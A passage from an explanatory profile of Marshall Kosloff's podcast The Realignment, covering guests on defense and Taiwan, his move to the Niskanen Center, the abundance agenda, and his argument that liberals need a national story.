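Two later guests took the other side. In December the columnist Shadi Hamid, who had protested against the Iraq War, defended American power while acknowledging its past misuse. In March 2026 Madeline Hart, who wrote *Mobilization* with Sankar, argued that preparing industry for war would help prevent one. She also thought ordinary Americans could benefit materially from defense investment, while Hartung and Freeman see that spending as a drain on the country. To settle this disagreement, a listener would need to know what the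 same money would achieve in housing, research or tax cuts. Kosloff never had the two sides on together.

In January 2026 George Dougherty, the author of *Beast in the Machine*, told Kosloff that robotics and AI were causing a military revolution as large as the one mechanization caused a century earlier. He thought the talk about drones missed the main change, which he called "universal precision". When cheap weapons hit their targets as reliably as expensive ones, an army needs far fewer shots to do the same damage. Dougherty put the gain in lethality at 100 to 1,000 times, a range so wide that it is better read as a rough guess than a measurement.

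He also argued that small states and armed groups were innovating faster than the United States and its established contractors. He and Kosloff discussed which of today's weapons would prove as outdated as the battleship did in the Second World War. Jerry Hendrix had suggested the aircraft carrier on Arsenal of Democracy in 2024, since it could soon be too costly to risk losing. Dougherty's thesis is hard to reconcile with Doran's view that wars remain slow and heavy, unless both sides acquire precise weapons and then need enormous numbers of them.

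Kosloff returned to the subject of Taiwan on May 28, 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping in China. His guest was Eyck Freymann, a Hoover Fellow at Stanford University who wrote *Defending Taiwan*. Freymann came to the subject through China's global ambitions. In *Uniting America's National Powers to Prevent a War Over Taiwan*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, he recalled following Chinese investment from Sri Lanka to Tanzania, Greece and Greenland.

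The episode's title was a question about how the United States could deter an invasion of Taiwan in 2027. American officials say Xi wants his forces to be able to take the island by then, which does not mean he has decided to attack. Kosloff and Freymann also discussed Taiwan's semiconductors, its domestic politics and "gray-zone" conflict, in which China applies pressure without starting a war. Warships and missiles are less useful against this pressure because each step is too small to justify a military response.

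## The Niskanen Center and the argument for a liberal story

The Realignment began its first season at the Niskanen Center on September 11, 2025. Kosloff opened by speaking briefly about Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist whom a gunman had killed in Utah the day before. He then talked with Steve Teles, by then a regular guest, about Abundance 2025, a conference held in Washington the previous week. Kosloff had spent most of his career asking other people to explain their ideas, but that season he published his own argument that the most urgent task for American liberals is to find a story about their country that voters will recognize.

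### Posts at Niskanen

Niskanen opened in 2015 and holds that a free market and an effective government depend on each other. In the Niskanen Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), its president, R.J. Lyman, calls for a "reconstructed liberalism" that can stop ethnonationalist authoritarianism by delivering for all Americans. The association with Niskanen was a considerable change for a show whose first guest was J.D. Vance, but the center still works with Republicans. In the annual report, Jason Smith, the Republican chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, thanks Niskanen for research on the child tax credit.

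Kosloff seems to have joined the Niskanen Center as a senior fellow and later taken a staff job. Frames of Space (2025), an interview podcast, introduced him as a senior fellow that October. Lawfare's contributor page for him, which lists no articles, also calls him a senior fellow. The annual report lists him among the staff as director of special projects, and not among the senior fellows. Per Capita's *In Conversation with Marshall Kosloff*, another podcast interview, gives him both titles.

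Kosloff's staff job spans the center's Abundance and Dynamism, Captured Economy, and State Capacity initiatives, according to his Niskanen Center biography. "Captured economy" refers to a 2017 thesis, associated with Brink Lindsey, that well-connected groups bend market rules to protect their own incomes.

The Realignment's connection to Niskanen is fairly loose. The center has a web page for the show, but its annual report describes only two Niskanen podcasts, The Science of Politics and The Vital Center. The Realignment kept its own newsletter and online bookshop.

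On December 19, 2025, Kosloff announced the Niskanen Summer Institute, a program for undergraduates, in an episode about the cost of living. In February, he reminded listeners that applications were due on the 27th. According to the Niskanen Center, one LinkedIn post about the institute drew 18,000 views and more than 2,000 clicks. The institute partly provides the center-left with the kind of training Kosloff received on the right, though it is unclear how much of the program was his idea.

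### Abundance and state capacity

The abundance agenda is a program for raising the supply of housing, energy and other goods by removing barriers and making government more effective. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson popularized the name with their 2025 book *Abundance*. In housing, for example, if local rules stop anyone from adding homes, a subsidy for renters mostly pushes up rents, because renters have more money to spend on the same number of apartments. Supporters therefore want to change the rules before subsidizing renters, or at least at the same time.

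The movement grew out of YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") activism, which presses cities to allow more building. Ned Resnikoff of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, discussed that history with Kosloff in February 2026. According to Podfriend, they also talked about using the same tools, regulatory reform and public investment, to increase the supply of medical care and childcare. Niskanen already applies the idea to medicine by promoting state laws that ease licensing for doctors from abroad, and 21 states have passed such reforms.

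Making government more effective means building state capacity, the government's ability to carry out its decisions. A city can legalize apartments and still fail to build a rail line if it has nobody who can manage the contract. Niskanen had five full-time staff working on state capacity in 2025. They study the civil service, government software and administrative procedure (the steps an agency must complete before it can act). They also look for ways to tell officials quickly whether a policy is working, so that the officials can correct it.

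Kosloff discussed the subject in April 2026 with Hannah Garden-Monheit, a former Federal Trade Commission official who had interviewed 45 veterans of the Biden administration about their struggles to get things done. He suggested that the government needed better "central casting" to illustrate successful governance. He seems to have meant that voters need to see particular people doing the work well. He offered this idea about storytelling alongside Garden-Monheit's recommendations for improving the services themselves.

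People with very different politics can support abundance. Teles compared the movement to the Progressives of a century ago in *Varieties of Abundance*, a Niskanen paper he discussed on the show in August 2025. Theodore Roosevelt, Woodrow Wilson and Herbert Hoover shared a critique of the American state but took it in different directions. Teles counted six present or potential camps in the abundance movement, from the left-wing "Red Plenty" to the right-wing "Dark Abundance". All six want more supply, a more capable state and less protection for incumbents who profit from scarcity.

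This breadth helps in Congress, where Niskanen worked on a housing bill with Senators Tim Scott, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. It helps less in an election, because people who agree on permits may disagree on immigration or Trump. In the September premiere, Kosloff and Teles discussed tension between the movement's left-liberal wings and the Dark Abundance group.

Kosloff's guests also questioned whether better administration could excite voters. In January 2026, Saikat Chakrabarti, president of the policy group New Consensus, discussed why voters angry at the status quo want more from politics than "making the DMV work better". Frank DiStefano, who writes about party realignments, had been more hopeful in October 2025. He and Kosloff thought abundance, especially in its less technical versions, could force institutions to state their goals.

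### From center-right to center-left

Frames of Space describes Kosloff as having moved politically "from the center-right to the center-left". His early positions are hard to document because he mostly asked questions.

He was still a media fellow at Hudson when he appeared on Hidden Forces' *How to Think About This Political Moment*. His "realignment framework" is a way to explain why coalitions change, and a person can use it without belonging to either party. He and the host, Demetri Kofinas, spent the first hour applying it to foreign policy, including war in Israel and the risk of a wider conflict with Iran. In the second hour they discussed the 2024 election, the regulation of AI and social media, and the danger of another world war.

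By October 2025 his work also had a partisan purpose. Frames of Space said it covered how Democrats could achieve the abundance agenda in the states. In 2020, all the officeholders he listed as past podcast guests were Republicans, but the members of Congress he interviewed or was due to interview between June 2025 and June 2026 (Jake Auchincloss, Josh Harder and Ruben Gallego) are all Democrats. Niskanen's annual report also quotes Harder praising the center's help in identifying "costly red tape".

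Kosloff still invited guests from the New Right, including Oren Cass of American Compass in July 2025. By February 2026 he was also talking about the movement with one of its critics, Laura Field, author of *Furious Minds*. They discussed its intellectual branches: the Claremont Institute, the postliberals and the national conservatives.

No single event or argument stands out in public accounts of why Kosloff changed his mind. In his Per Capita interview, he and the host, Joe Waters, discussed why structural economic change matters as much as cultural identity. That belief fits the center-left, but it doesn't explain the move, since Vance had made a similar point on the first episode. Lindsey explained his own change more clearly, telling Kosloff that events in the 21st century had "mugged" him out of his libertarianism.

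### "The Missing Liberal Story"

Since 2023, Kosloff had wanted the show to propose remedies as well as describe realignments. His most developed proposal is "The Missing Liberal Story", an essay for the States Forum Journal. He released a 20-minute audio version on February 24, 2026.

The States Forum is a Democratic-leaning group that wants to rebuild liberalism, starting with state governments. Daniel Squadron, a co-founder and former New York legislator, had told Kosloff the previous August that the center-left lacked a worldview as coherent as that of Trump's movement. He proposed building one around representative democracy, fair markets, effective government and personal freedom. The essay appeared in an issue on "double security", James Madison's term for the protection people gain when state and federal governments check each other.

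Kosloff's central claim is that liberals must tell a story that resonates with voters if they hope to change American politics. The notes for a later episode describe this story as a coherent account of the country's past, present and future. A policy proposal usually covers only what a government would do next, and leaves out how the country reached this point and where it is going. Frames of Space reports that he wants liberal communicators to emphasize the destination more.

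He developed the argument in a series of interviews with Danielle Lee Tomson, who writes the newsletter Failure to Communicate. She uses the term "authenticity gap" for a growing mismatch between what people expect and how they live. Someone who did what was asked and still can't afford a house wants to know why. Tomson and Kosloff think technocratic politics leaves too little room for such questions because technocrats go straight to the remedy, while populists start with an explanation.

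They also contrasted the two sides' media. Over several decades the right built media that were "participatory" and "oppositional", so the audience could join a fight against people in power. After 2024, the center-left responded with top-down marketing and ideas that no larger story connected. This matters for Kosloff's proposal because, if participation gave the right much of its strength, even an excellent story will not do the same for liberals unless they also have somewhere to tell it and people who want to repeat it.

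The Democratic slogan "strong floor, no ceiling" illustrates the difference between a message and a story. It describes a clear goal, basic security for everyone and no limit on ambition, but doesn't identify who let that security erode. In December 2025, Kosloff interviewed Oliver Libby about the book *Strong Floor, No Ceiling*. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was using the same phrase at the time. The Connector's *Searching For a New Politics of Meaning* quotes a critic who called the slogan "designed by (and for) donors, not voters".

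The Connector also discusses a paper by the political scientists Sam Rosenfeld and Daniel Schlozman that supports Kosloff's view of policy. After 2016, leading Democratic advisers concluded that they had lost touch with working-class voters, and they designed an ambitious economic program to win them back. Rosenfeld and Schlozman think the advisers expected too much of policy, and that the Biden administration's achievements were limited and vulnerable as a result.

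In remarks that The Connector reproduces, Field traces the problem back to early liberal thinkers, who wanted to stop people killing each other over religion and so turned attention away from ultimate questions and toward trade, industry and science. On this view, liberals who avoid talking about the meaning of life are following that tradition. A liberal story would therefore have to inspire people without bringing back the fanaticism that liberalism was meant to calm. Kosloff's interest in the country's history and future may be a way around this difficulty, because it is a smaller subject than the meaning of life.

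### The case for fusion

For the season finale on April 15, 2026, Tomson took over as interviewer and questioned Kosloff about the essay. He first gave a monologue on what he had learned since the 2024 election. The two then argued for a fusion of the left and liberals, who have spent much of the Trump era fighting each other for control of the Democratic Party.

On the right, fusionism is the name for the alliance that free-market conservatives and religious traditionalists formed after the Second World War. Its main magazine was National Review, where Kosloff once worked, and in July 2025 he interviewed Sam Tanenhaus about the magazine's founder, William F. Buckley. The conservative groups disagreed about a good deal but were united by their opposition to communism. The groups in Kosloff's version both oppose Trump, but that may not be enough to hold them together once Trump leaves office.

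The bargain in the Chakrabarti interview was that the center should start believing in big goals and the left should embrace pragmatism. In his episode of The Realignment, Michael Laskawy, who edits the States Forum Journal, offers another basis for agreement. He thinks liberals could settle their factional fights through a shared belief in the "American Promise".

The captured-economy thesis might give the left and abundance supporters a common opponent in the groups that rig markets. The left could take these to be corporations, while abundance supporters could take them to be homeowners who block construction or professions that keep out competitors. But the two camps would soon have to decide which of these groups to confront first.

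### Economic populism and the polls

Many on the left think liberals already have a good story, in which a few very rich people and companies hold too much power and government should take it back. Austin Ahlman and Ben Winsor of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, made the case for economic populism to Kosloff in February 2026. They also discussed populist objections to abundance and why the center was failing to respond to the political challenges of the time.

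They drew on Franklin Roosevelt's campaigns. In 1936 he attacked "economic royalists" and carried 46 of the 48 states. He offered voters an explanation for their troubles and an opponent to blame, and he could point to what he had already done about both. It is hard to say how much the story contributed to his victory, because the economy was also recovering and his programs were employing millions.

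Some polls also favored populism over abundance, and Kosloff asked Thompson and Auchincloss about them when he interviewed the two in June 2025 at WelcomeFest, an annual gathering of the political center. Such polls test short statements, and a sentence about greedy corporations is easier to grasp than one about permits. They cannot show which program would make housing cheaper, but they are bad news for anyone who hopes to win an election on abundance.

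In a way the result supports Kosloff, since populism has a story and abundance is mostly a plan. The WelcomeFest panel discussed the value of "telling stories" over setting out plans, and broadening abundance beyond housing to include technology and progress. That might make the agenda more attractive, but it still doesn't name anyone who stands in the way.

Elizabeth Wilkins, who heads the Roosevelt Institute, took a position between the two camps. According to Brapodd, a podcast directory, she explained why the left had criticized abundance but agreed with Klein and Thompson about state capacity. She also thought small, tangible wins, such as banning junk fees, matter as much as big legislation. A voter who stops paying a fee has some evidence that the government is on their side, which a politician can build a story on.

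### Majority opinion and the meaning of moderation

Liam Kerr came on the show in October 2025 to discuss *Deciding to Win*, a report on the Democrats' defeat that called for a "common sense renewal" of the party. *Deciding to Win* argues that Democrats should move toward the opinions most voters already hold. This has practical advantages over Kosloff's approach. A party can drop an unpopular position before the next election, and pollsters can check whether voters have noticed. A national story may take years to spread, and nobody can be sure in advance that it will work. Voters who think Democrats are wrong about the border may also hear such a story as an attempt to change the subject.

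The episode notes link to a precedent, the report that the Republican Party commissioned after losing in 2012, which advised Republicans to support immigration reform. Trump did the opposite and won in 2016, so a party can evidently recover by ignoring this kind of advice. But Trump also promised to protect Social Security and Medicare, which brought him closer to majority opinion than many Republican leaders had been. Both Kerr and Kosloff can therefore cite his victory in support of their views.

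Kosloff worked out much of his reply with Teles. In July 2025 they argued that a party has to take on its own side to show that it has changed, which is close to Kerr's position. By February 2026 they were more critical of the center. They complained that it drifts toward a bland, "aesthetic" moderation when it should be picking fights. As a better model, they offered the school reformers of the 2000s and 2010s, who wanted something specific and were willing to fight teachers' unions, a powerful group in their own party, to get it.

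They returned to the subject on June 3, 2026, the day of WelcomeFest in Washington. Both defended moderation as a personality trait and an instinct, but they distinguished "higher" from "lower" forms of it as an approach to politics. Judging by the February conversation, the lower form is probably a matter of tone and splitting the difference, while the higher form involves a cause worth fighting for. Kosloff was due to speak at the event that day alongside Senator Ruben Gallego and Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, about the political center's lack of a broad story for voters who reject the status quo.

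### Organizing and nerve

Two other diagnoses would make a new story less urgent. Rosenfeld and Schlozman blame the Democrats' weakness on a hollow party that neglected local organization and its allies in civil society. The Connector likewise favors organizing on a massive scale, which has to start with listening to what people care about. Organizers who work this way would expect a story to come out of those conversations and might distrust one from a Washington think tank.

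Some people closer to Kosloff support the other diagnosis. Lindsey (2026) describes a split within the center-left and center-right in the introduction to *Responding to the crisis of liberalism, Jonathan Rauch*, an interview with the writer. Some liberals see extremism as a misguided response to serious problems that their own side neglected. Others think liberals are losing ground largely because of a "failure of nerve". Kosloff's talk of an anti-status-quo moment puts him nearer the first group. If the second group is right, liberals already have achievements worth describing and mainly need the confidence to defend them.
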